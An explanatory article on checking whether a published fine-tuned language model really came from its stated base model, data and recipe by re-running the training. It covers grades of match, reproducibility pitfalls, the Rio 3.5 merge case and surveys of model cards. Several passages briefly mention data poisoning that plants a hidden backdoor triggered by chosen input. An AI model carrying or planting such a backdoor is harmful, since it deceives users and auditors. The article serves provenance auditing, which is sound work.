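# Verifying a claimed fine-tune by re-running its training from the base model

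## What the claim says and how a re-run tests it

A fine-tune is a machine-learning model made by training an existing model further, usually on far less data than the original training. Developers publish fine-tunes on public hubs, often stating which model they started from and what data they used. The most direct test of such a statement is for a second party to re-run the training from the same starting model and compare the result with the published file.

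Suppose a hub lists a checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) as "base model B, fine-tuned on dataset D". A user can't tell from the listing whether anything else happened to the weights, such as training on other data or an edit by hand. On Hugging Face, the base model and datasets are fields at the top of a text file called the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader types these fields in or lets a software library fill them in, and the hub uses the card to classify the model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a compressed copy. The documentation describes no check of the fields against the weights. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* explains that a publisher may also leave sections out or publish without a card.

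A case from June 2026 shows how much a model card can misdescribe the released file. The city of Rio de Janeiro released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights, and presented it as better than the technology of large AI companies, according to Gonçalves (2026) in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*. The original card, which survives in a re-upload titled *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", Qwen being Alibaba's family of open models. Then the user 00INDEX (2026), writing for the Shanghai lab Nex-AGI in a complaint on the lab's code repository, reported that every weight was a blend of about 0.6 parts Nex-AGI's own model and 0.4 parts Qwen. The lab found no evidence of any training by the city's team, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026). In the corrected card, prefeitura-rio's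 *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, the city apologizes and describes a merge of the two models, followed by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model). It says the problem arose because the merged version was uploaded instead of the distilled one. The first card was right to name Qwen but omitted Nex-AGI's model.

### What happens in a fine-tune

A neural network's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine its output for any given input. Training adjusts them in small steps. In one training step the program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce the loss (the gradient), and then changes the weights. The optimizer is the rule for that last operation. The simplest optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient.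 AdamW, a common choice, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and scales each weight's change by them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a paper on auditing fine-tunes that run in the cloud, write the update as

$$\theta_{t+1},\, s_{t+1} = \text{Update}(\theta_t,\, s_t,\, \nabla\theta_t,\, \eta)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $s_t$ for the optimizer's running averages, $\nabla\theta_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for settings such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each change. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so one changed example in the first batch can alter, if only slightly, every step that follows.

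Supervised fine-tuning applies such steps to pairs of a prompt and a desired answer to raise the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources. It leaves the base weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ beside a large weight matrix $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow matrices have a width of 16, then $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Some publishers release only the trained matrices, called an adapter, which the user adds to a copy of the base that the publisher never touched. Others merge the adapter into the base and release the full weights, so the user has to trust that nothing else changed.

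Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the examples. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and the same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and for a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same weights by comparing the SHA-256 hashes of their files, which are 64 characters long.

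### The claim as a function

With these terms, the hub entry becomes an equation:

$$\text{released weights} = \text{Train}(\text{base},\ \text{data},\ \text{recipe})$$

The recipe covers everything that determines the result apart from the base model and the data: the code, the library versions, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data), the seeds, the order of the examples and the hardware layout. Researchers who build formal verification systems state the claim in much the same way. In Jin and colleagues' version, a client trusts the hash of the starting weights and wants to verify that a checkpoint came from a given number of steps on a given dataset under a given configuration. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise starts from a hash of the initial weights, a commitment to the dataset (a published value that ties the trainer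 to one dataset) and a description of the training program, including the numerical precision and the policy for choosing seeds.

The equation is stricter than the hub entry. If a model was also trained on a second, unmentioned dataset, "fine-tuned on D" is still true of it, but the equation doesn't hold. The user can therefore use a re-run to find out whether anything *else* happened.

Any of the three arguments can be false while the other two are true. The base was part of the dispute over Reflection 70B in 2024. Its maker said it came from Meta's Llama 3.1, but users' analyses suggested that it performed more like the older Llama 3, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. The publisher may also have added, dropped or altered examples in the data. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points are enough to plant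 a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. A false recipe may be a mistake, such as a wrong learning rate in the model card, or it may hide a second stage of training.

The word "Train" can be false too. If the Rio weights $R$ were about $0.6N + 0.4Q$, with $N$ for Nex-AGI's model and $Q$ for Qwen, then

$$R - Q \approx 0.6\,(N - Q).$$

The left side is the update, the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, which is what the card's claim was about. Here it was a scaled-down copy of the difference between another lab's model and Qwen. An independent training run from Qwen would not be expected to produce such a copy, so a faithful re-run of the training that the first card described would almost certainly have produced a different update.

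Finally, the publisher may have uploaded the wrong file. Rio's team gave this explanation, and so did Reflection's maker when outside tests produced scores well below the announced ones. A re-run can help an honest publisher because it should regenerate the correct file. However, a mismatch shows only that some term in the equation is wrong, not which one.

### Three grades of confirmation

Re-running the training gives the verifier, the party that checks the claim, a second set of weights to compare with the published one. The more closely the two sets match, the more the re-run confirms the claim.

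**Bitwise match.** The two sets of weights are identical in every bit, so their hashes match too. The published file is then exactly what the declared base, data and recipe produce. This rules out a different base, undeclared examples, an extra training stage or a later edit, unless the change left no trace in the weights and so cannot harm the user. A match does not show that the declared inputs are harmless. Donaghy and colleagues, who trained a model at the company Gensyn so that outsiders could check each step bit for bit, note that such a check does not remove a model's biases, though an auditor can be certain which ones may be present. The verifier also has to read the code, because a "training script" that downloads finished weights and copies them into place would reproduce perfectly.

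**Close weights.** The two sets of weights differ, but the distance between them (the reproduction error) is below a tolerance, the largest error the verifier attributes to noise. Most of that noise comes from floating-point rounding, which varies between machines. The verifier has to judge the distance relative to the size of the update, because fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that two models fine-tuned from the same base on unrelated data have almost identical weights. Measured this way, a close result is strong evidence against large departures from the claim, such as a different base, a merge, a wholesale change of dataset, or no training at all. It does not rule out departures whose effect is smaller than the tolerance, and adding a handful of training examples may well have an effect that small.

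**Similar behavior only** means that the weights differ by more than the tolerance, but the two models get similar scores or give similar answers. This rules out very little, because many different sets of weights can produce the same score, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, points out that a model's final behavior does not by itself establish that the provider followed the declared process. Jin and colleagues describe one behavioral method that involves planting a backdoor in the training data and checking for it afterward. By their account, it catches only a provider who skipped the fine-tuning and returned the base model. In the Reflection case, disappointing scores raised suspicion but could not by themselves distinguish a bad upload from a false claim.

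Current openness standards target the weakest grade. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. A publisher can fully meet that definition without giving anyone the means to get a bitwise match.

### The comparison with reproducible builds

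Programmers have dealt with a very similar problem. A compiler turns source code into a binary that people mostly cannot read. Anyone who downloads the binary has to trust that it came from the published source and that no intruder on the build server tampered with it. The remedy is to let others compile the source independently. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit, which is usually checked with a hash. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes how several outsiders can then agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect.

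Training seems to fit this scheme, since the base model, data and recipe correspond to the source and the weights to the binary. Hatta proposes applying the practice to AI, but acknowledges that even a release in the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, with all 17 components disclosed, does not ensure that a user who rebuilds the model will get bit-identical weights.

One reason is that ordinary training code generally produces slightly different weights on two different kinds of GPU, whereas a compiler can normally produce the same binary on two different processors. Donaghy and colleagues therefore separate determinism (the same machine and software give the same bits each time) from cross-hardware reproducibility (different kinds of hardware give the same bits). The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism.

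Differences between training runs are also less localized than differences between software builds. When two builds of a program disagree, the cause may be a timestamp, a user name or a directory path inside the binary, though GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that even identifying the cause can take real work. Developers can fix such causes at the source, so they can require identical files. In notes on the definition, Reproducible Builds contributors ruled out any "specialized comparator", meaning a tool that would accept two unequal files as close enough. In training, a rounding difference enters at one step, carries into the next and can spread through the weights. Where exactness is out of reach, Hatta accepts a "reproducibility budget" that states the permitted numerical tolerance and the statistical test for it. This seems unavoidable for training, but it gives up the main attraction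 of the original idea, that nobody has to argue about how close is close enough.

The inputs are also harder to inspect. A matching build is reassuring largely because people can read the source, but few people will read a whole training dataset. Privacy and copyright law may also prevent the publisher from sharing it. Recompiling a program is usually cheap, but repeating someone else's training can be so expensive that *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) calls it impractical to leave that burden with the reader.

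### What a public starting point makes easier

Verifying a fine-tune is much easier than verifying a model trained from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random weights. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training, treats this as a fundamental obstacle because two runs from different random starts end at different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to recompute. A fine-tune starts from a public file. The shuffling of the data is still random, as are the adapter's starting values when LoRA is used, but the publisher can disclose the seeds that determine both.

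A fine-tune is also easier to re-run because it usually takes far fewer steps than training from scratch, so one verifier can often hope to repeat all of them. Gensyn's model has only 1.6 billion weights, but training it from scratch took 48 GPUs almost 28 days. Donaghy and colleagues consider replaying that whole run on one machine infeasible and instead ask many volunteers to check single steps.

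The verifier can also fix one input to the equation, the exact version of the base model, before training starts. A model's name doesn't identify a fixed version, because a publisher can replace the files under that name, as Rio's team said it would do with its own upload. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which replays training runs exactly in order to delete data from models, resolves each model name to a 40-character identifier of one fixed version and hashes the prepared data files. The paper notes that a recorded hash offers no protection against someone who controls both the file and the record. This is less of a concern for a fine-tune of somebody else's model, since the reference hash can come from the base model's publisher rather than the party making the claim.

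A matching hash shows that the verifier has the genuine base model, but only the re-run can test whether the fine-tune started from it. The hash check takes minutes, and a verifier whose copy fails it should find the right file before continuing, because every later step would otherwise start from the wrong weights.

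## What must be fixed before training can be repeated: data, order, seeds and settings

After confirming the base model's hash, the verifier still needs the data and the training recipe, including settings that few people think of as part of the method. If the model card omits a value, the verifier may be able to read it from the released files or guess it. Otherwise, the verifier can get it only from the publisher's records. How much a missing value matters depends on the grade of confirmation sought. For example, shuffling the same examples differently changes almost every trained weight, which rules out a bitwise match, but it may hardly affect the model's test scores.

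### The base model and the examples

Training must start from the exact revision of the base model, not a near-equivalent. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared fine-tunes of models that differed only in their pretraining seed. That seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. If the model card gives only the base model's name, the verifier can usually still find the revision, because the hub keeps a repository's history and publishers rarely replace weight files more than a few times.

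A dataset's name is not enough either, since publishers often filter the data before training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Some of their experiments used a pool of 62,562 examples with written-out reasoning. Filtering and setting aside validation examples reduced this to 59,107, so anyone who had the pool but not the filtering code would train on 3,455 extra examples. A verifier could not regenerate the data either, because commercial models wrote much of the reasoning and would probably write something different the second time. In such a case the publisher has to release the final file, because nobody can reconstruct the exact rows from the weights.

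The order of the rows in that file matters even if the training code shuffles them. A shuffle seed determines a permutation of row numbers, so the same seed applied to a rearranged file gives a different sequence of examples.

### From text to training targets

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces of words that the model processes. A chat template wraps each turn of a conversation in markers that show who is speaking, so a wrong template changes every training example. Publishers normally include both files with the checkpoint, but the training code may have used a different template. According to *sft trainer*, a mirror of the documentation for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library TRL, TRL automatically patches the template of some model families, such as Qwen3, when the user restricts the loss to the assistant's replies.

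The loss mask determines which tokens count toward the loss. For prompt-completion data, TRL counts only the completion by default, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the setting that extends the loss to the whole sequence. With the wrong mask, the model also learns to write prompts, or doesn't learn from text that it should. The released files may not record the mask, but only a few masks are common, so the verifier can try each one.

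Packing puts several short examples into one input sequence to save computation. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 examples averaging 500 tokens, and the maximum length is 2,048. Without packing, batches of 32 give 1,250 updates. With perfect packing, the same text fits into about 9,800 sequences, which give about 305 updates. A verifier can therefore often tell from the step count in the release whether the publisher packed the data. The maximum length also determines where the code cuts off long examples.

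Batch size is easy to misread because many programs ask for the size per GPU. As Hugging Face's *Comparing performance across distributed setups* explains, a setting of 64 on two GPUs means 128 examples per update. Gradient accumulation raises the total by adding the gradients of several small batches before each update. The global batch size is the per-GPU batch size multiplied by the number of GPUs and the number of accumulated batches.

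Splitting the same global batch into smaller batches of a different size may change the result. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user who had set the seed and turned off dropout and shuffling got a first-step loss of 4.0953 from four batches of 16, but 4.0978 from 16 batches of four. One possible cause is how the code averages the loss. If one small batch has 10 target tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 30 with a mean loss of 4, the mean of the two means is 3, but the mean over all 40 tokens is 3.5. Code that averages each small batch separately gives extra weight to tokens in short examples, and the amount depends on how the batch is split.

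### Optimizer, precision and adapter

With AdamW, the optimizer from the previous section, each update follows these equations:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the running averages of gradients and of their squares, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The verifier needs the four constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ (the weight decay). Publishers often leave these at the library's defaults, which makes them fairly easy to guess.

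The learning rate $\eta_t$ is harder because it changes during training. A card that gives "learning rate 2e-4" usually states only the peak, not how long the rate took to rise or how it fell afterward. The number of GPUs can also affect the schedule. Hugging Face's Accelerate library advances the schedule once per GPU at each update, so a warm-up of 100 schedule steps lasts 50 updates on two GPUs and 100 on one. A verifier who repeats a multi-GPU run on one GPU would therefore get the wrong learning rates, even with the same global batch. A wrong peak changes the size of the total weight update and often the model's behavior.

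Precision is the number format the program uses to store and compute weights, gradients and running averages. The released file shows only the format in which the publisher saved the weights. The format used in training determines how values are rounded at every step, so guessing it wrong rules out a bitwise match even if the model's behavior barely changes.

For a LoRA fine-tune, the adapter's rank is the smaller dimension of the released matrices, and the configuration file normally lists the other adapter settings. Merging the adapter into the base hides some of this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos merged their Qwen adapters, which covered only every third mixture-of-experts layer, because the library could not load them back. A verifier can subtract the base from a merged model to see which matrices changed. Each change should have approximately the rank of $BA$, since the merge introduces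 rounding error.

The adapter's starting values also matter from the first update. In standard LoRA, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix $W$, then, apart from a constant scale,

$$\nabla_B = G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = B^{\top} G.$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero and the first update changes only $B$, in a direction that depends on $A$. Two runs with the same data but different starting values of $A$ therefore diverge at the first update. If the publisher released the adapter unmerged, a verifier may be able to recover the seed without training, by generating the starting $A$ for each likely seed and checking whether the released $A$ still correlates with it.

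Dropout sets a random fraction of the values inside the network to zero during training. The verifier needs the dropout rate and the exact random draws, which a seed alone may not reproduce. Donaghy and colleagues note that the same seed produces different draws on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own random number generator. A publisher who wants others to repeat the training can avoid the problem by setting dropout to zero.

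Library versions matter because the code fills in whatever the publisher did not set. TRL's default learning rate is 2e-5, according to Mintlify's *sft trainer*, another copy of its documentation, while the default in the underlying Transformers library is 5e-5. *What's Changed*, a set of release notes for Transformers, reports that the library now chooses the number format automatically when loading a model. It used to load weights in 32 bits by default, so the same script can give different results a year later. A milder change is TRL's current default loss, which, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, uses the same mathematics as the ordinary loss but skips work on masked tokens, so any difference should come only from rounding.

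AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* recommends logging the full resolved configuration, which includes any defaults the software applied. It also recommends keeping the number of GPUs and the division of work among them constant, because changing either can alter the arithmetic. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs* also recommends recording the code commit and a file listing the installed packages. It warns publishers to commit their changes before launching a run, because otherwise the recorded commit won't match the code that ran.

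### Why one seed can give different batches

PyTorch, the framework under most fine-tuning code, includes a sampler that divides the data among GPUs. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*, it works as follows:

1. It adds the epoch number (an epoch is one pass over the data) to the shuffle seed and draws a random permutation of the row numbers.
2. If the rows do not divide evenly among the GPUs, it repeats rows from the start of the permutation. With a different setting it drops rows from the end instead.
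3. Each GPU takes every $R$-th entry, where $R$ is the number of GPUs, starting from its own position. The data loader then cuts each GPU's list into batches.

Suppose a dataset has ten rows and the seed gives the order 7, 2, 9, 0, 4, 6, 1, 8, 3, 5. With two GPUs and two rows per GPU, the first update uses rows 7 and 9 on one GPU and rows 2 and 0 on the other. A verifier who has four GPUs and keeps two rows per GPU gets eight rows in the first update. Reducing the setting to one row per GPU restores the first two batches, but the last one still differs. On two GPUs, it contains rows 3 and 5. Ten rows don't divide evenly among four GPUs, so the sampler appends rows 7 and 2 to make twelve entries, and the model trains on those two rows a second time.

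With this sampler, a verifier who keeps the global batch size constant gets the same batches until the end of each epoch. The verifier must also reproduce the publisher's bugs. For example, the sampler reuses the same order in every epoch unless the script passes it the epoch number. If the publisher's script omits this step, a verifier who adds it will no longer match the original data order.

Data-loading workers are background processes that read and prepare the examples the sampler has chosen, so they do not affect the sampler's order. However, they can affect random operations on the examples, such as cutting a text at a random point, because PyTorch seeds each worker with a base seed plus the worker's ID.

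With streaming, however, the program reads the dataset from start to finish in pieces called shards, and the worker count changes the order itself. The forum thread *Keeping IterableDataset node-wise split fixed during DDP* quotes an example with 512 shards and eight GPUs, in which each GPU gets 64 shards and each of its four workers gets 16. With two workers per GPU, each worker would get 32. Suppose one GPU has shards A to D, with two batches in each, and the loader takes one batch from each worker in turn. A single worker delivers A1, A2, B1, B2, C1, C2, D1, D2. If one worker has A and B and another has C and D, the order becomes A1, C1, A2, C2, B1, D1, B2, D2.

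Streamed data also has to be shuffled differently. Hugging Face's *Stream* describes a program that picks examples at random from a buffer, which holds 1,000 by default, and replaces each one with the next example from the stream. When workers have different shards, the same random draws pick different examples. A program that stops and resumes loses the buffer's contents and refills it with new data. If the publisher's run crashed halfway, an uninterrupted re-run will not process the examples in the same order, so the verifier has to know where the crash happened.

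Some data loaders can keep the order of the training data the same on different hardware if certain settings match. NVIDIA's *Reproducible Scaling* requires, among other things, the same global batch size and the same total number of workers across all GPUs. Four GPUs with one worker each can then get the same batches as one GPU with four workers that accumulates four small batches per update. MosaicML's loader needs the same global batch size and the same value of a setting called `num_canonical_nodes`. According to MosaicML's *Elastic Determinism*, this setting defaults to the number of machines in the first run. A publisher who trained on four machines may therefore never have set it, but a verifier with one machine has to set it to four. Donaghy and colleagues made the order of their training data depend only on the seed and the data.

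### How much seeds and order change the model

Fine-tuning is sensitive to the seed, as Dodge and colleagues documented in 2020 and newer studies have measured on larger language models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one LoRA configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set both the adapter's starting values and the data order. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek reasoning questions. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The weakest model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a seed produces such a poor result.

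Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone causes most of the spread in loss, at least when training from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. So a publisher who discloses only one of the two seeds has probably not narrowed the outcome much. A disclosed seed also may not control what the reader assumes it does. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the declared seed never reached the code that shuffled the data, so three runs with different seeds all used the same order.

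Order alone also matters in fine-tuning. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes two fine-tunes on cybersecurity texts with the same rows and number of epochs. They differed only in how a fixed shuffle ordered the rows, but their scores on one test were 13 points apart. Validation loss varied by only about 0.00005 between runs, too little to rank them, so a verifier who compared only this loss would have missed the difference.

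Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, explains why the optimizer makes order matter more. Over a short stretch of training the weights move little, so each batch has nearly the same gradient wherever it comes. The simplest optimizer adds these gradients with equal weight, and to a first approximation their order makes no difference. An optimizer that keeps a running average of gradients spreads the effect of each one over later steps. After $K$ steps, leaving out a term that does not depend on the order,

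$$\theta_K \approx \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{r=1}^{K} \left(1-\beta^{K-r+1}\right) g_r.$$

After 16 steps with momentum $\beta = 0.9$, the first gradient has had 81.5% of its full effect on the weights, and the last has had 10%. Swapping two batches therefore changes the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, rather than to $\eta^2$, which is much smaller. Sweeney confirmed this for AdamW by replaying batches in different orders from the same saved state with bit-identical arithmetic.

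Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on two mixtures of math and code, using 25 shuffles of each. A comparison based on one shuffle per mixture would have favored the wrong mixture 16.5% of the time at a learning rate of 5e-5 and 43.7% of the time at 2e-4. The average differences in loss were only about 0.001, so the result is better evidence that order can reverse close comparisons than that it usually changes a model greatly.

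The effect of a small discrepancy also depends on when it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, copied a network partway through, slightly changed one copy and trained both to the end. They measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A clear rise suggests that the copies reached different solutions. For a small image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a clear rise.

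Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which helps anyone re-running a fine-tune. But longer pre-training did not always improve stability. On two of the language tasks, the version of BERT (an older language model) with the most pre-training was the least stable, and longer pre-training also reduced stability in OLMo, a newer model. In these fine-tuning experiments, earlier changes had a larger effect than later ones, so an error in the warm-up or the first batches will probably affect the verifier's result more than one near the end.

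Some gaps matter much less than others for behavior. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, which was the point of the fine-tune, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos replaced 15,607 carefully selected examples with a random sample of the same size, the score fell from 69.5 to 69.0. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that one Llama fine-tune's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, but every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than its base.

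A missing stage of training is more serious. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that models trained in two phases failed to give the requested answer line on 33–40% of questions, against 12% for a model trained on the same kinds of data in one phase. A wrong template, loss mask or learning rate can also change what the model learns. But the bad seed produced a 41% failure rate even with the correct recipe, so a verifier can't conclude from one such score that the recipe was wrong.

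### A worked manifest

A manifest lists every input and its value. The one below describes an imaginary LoRA fine-tune of a model with 8 billion weights on 40,000 stored conversations. In the last column, "yes" means a verifier cannot realistically get a bitwise match without that line, "no" means the release normally contains the value, and "guess" means the verifier can try a few likely values.

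| Input | Entry | Does omitting it rule out a bitwise match? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Revision identifier and SHA-256 of each weight file | Guess: try the revisions in the repository |
| Data | SHA-256 of the final file, with rows in training order before shuffling | Yes, unless the public file is unfiltered and unchanged |
| Tokenizer and template | Hashes of both files as used in training | No, unless the training code patched the template |
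| Loss mask | Assistant replies only | Guess |
| Sequence length and packing | 2,048 tokens, no packing | Guess |
| Batch | 4 GPUs × 2 examples × 4 accumulated batches = 32 | Guess |
| Duration | 1 epoch, 1,250 updates | Guess |
| Learning rate | Peak 2e-4, 50 updates of linear warm-up, cosine decay to zero | Yes, unless the publisher used defaults |
| Optimizer | AdamW, $\beta_1$ = 0.9, $\beta_2$ = 0.999, $\epsilon$ = 1e-8, no weight decay | Guess |
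| Precision | Base in bfloat16, adapter and optimizer in 32 bits | Guess |
| Adapter | Rank 16, scale 32, all attention and feed-forward matrices | No; merging makes the rank approximate and hides the scale |
| Dropout | 0 | No; after a merge, guess |
| Seeds | 42 for adapter start, 42 for shuffling | Yes, unless the publisher used a common value |
| Data loading | PyTorch distributed sampler, epoch number set, 2 workers per GPU | Guess; with streaming, usually yes |
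| Software | Code commit, container hash, resolved configuration | Yes |
| Hardware | GPU model and division of work among the 4 GPUs | Yes, with ordinary training software |
| Interruptions | None | Yes, if a restart changed the data order or lost other state |

With two plausible masks, three schedules and four seeds, the verifier already faces 24 re-runs. A published loss for the first step makes the search much faster, because the verifier can reject many wrong combinations by running one batch through the base model. The adapter doesn't affect that loss because $B$ starts at zero, so the loss depends on the base model, the first batch, the template and the mask, but not on the learning rate or the adapter's starting values. TRL logs the loss only every tenth step by default, so a publisher who wants to allow this check should log the first step as well.

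## Whether published fine-tunes can be re-run in practice

Few publishers supply anything like the manifest above. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) examined model cards from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026, covering the top 100 and 200 others drawn at random. In the random group, 65% of the cards list training hyperparameters and 56% list a fixed seed, compared with only 34% and 22% in the top 100.

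The most popular models probably do worse because fewer of their cards are generated automatically. Hugging Face's training program, the Trainer, can write a card when training ends, and it wrote half of the cards in the random group but only 16% of those in the top 100. This also explains why 92 of the 110 seeds in the random group are 42, the Trainer's default. Automatic cards record settings from the actual run rather than from someone's memory.

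Broader surveys find less of the information needed to re-run training. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on 97,940 Hugging Face repositories with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a named dataset in 39% of them, hyperparameters in 25% and a link to a paper in 13.5%. Only about 9% had both a dataset and a paper. These numbers are hard to compare with those from Choi and colleagues, because the pool includes compressed copies of other models and the tool misses whatever it can't parse. The tool also found a source-code link in 59% of repositories, but that figure is a doubtful measure of published training code, because the tool reported a link for every one of the 1,082 image classifiers, which seems implausible.

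Across the hub, even the share of models with a card is uncertain. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts it at 67% and the median card length at about 238 words, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models have no card.

A detailed card can also omit something essential. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 of 100 cards covered the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but none of these details identifies the training data. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a sentiment classifier whose card lists every hyperparameter but never directly states what data the model was trained on. None of these surveys counted how many models come with everything needed for a re-run. The share is probably very small, since one missing item can prevent a re-run.

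### The most open releases

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes some of the most complete post-training releases. Its Tülu 3 models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 and go through three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 applies a similar sequence to a base model that Ai2 trained itself. *Olmo 3* (2025) states that the release includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for all stages. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, also lists training logs. Ai2 released another fully open model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that outsiders need all of this material to reproduce the institute's results.

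If a model's publisher releases a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, a verifier who doubts only the last stage can repeat it alone, starting from the checkpoint before it. The optimizer normally starts afresh at each stage, so the saved weights are enough to start from. Starting in the middle of a stage would also require the optimizer's running averages, which publishers rarely upload. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists stage checkpoints for Tülu 3, several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and the older Zephyr, with the snapshot hash of each. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists four for the open model Apertus 1.5, saved after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

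The contents of Llama 3.1's training corpus are unknown, according to Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*. Tülu 3 therefore has a gap that Olmo 3 doesn't. This doesn't prevent a re-run, because the base weights are public, but even a bitwise match wouldn't show what Meta put into them.

Complete data and code still do not guarantee a bitwise match. Hatta points out that the random numbers a program draws can depend on how it schedules work across machines, as well as on the seed. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study with a public corpus and recorded training configurations, states that its results are not bit-identical across devices. Its published models come from only one of its five seeds, so outsiders can repeat the other four runs but have no weights to compare with the results.

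### Open-R1 and DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models that it had fine-tuned on text generated by R1. It published the smaller models' weights but not that text. To try to reproduce the smaller models, Hugging Face's Open-R1 project used R1 to generate a replacement dataset and trained on it (Hugging Face, *Open R1*, 2025).

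Hugging Face tried to reproduce a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hugging Face also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but changed one setting in how it encodes word positions so that the model could handle longer texts. *OpenR1 Qwen 7B* describes an early attempt that used only mathematical reasoning. A later attempt, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, used 350,000 examples from mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face itself measured all the scores below.

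| Test | DeepSeek's model | Open-R1, mathematics only | Open-R1, all three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.3 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.5 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.4 | 42.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 37.4 | not reported | 39.4 |

The later model scores slightly higher than DeepSeek's on three tests and 4.5 points lower on MATH-500. Hugging Face presents it as a replication of the original's reasoning capabilities, which seems fair, but it does not test how DeepSeek made its file. Hugging Face got close to the original's scores with different training text, so similar scores can't show that two models had the same training data.

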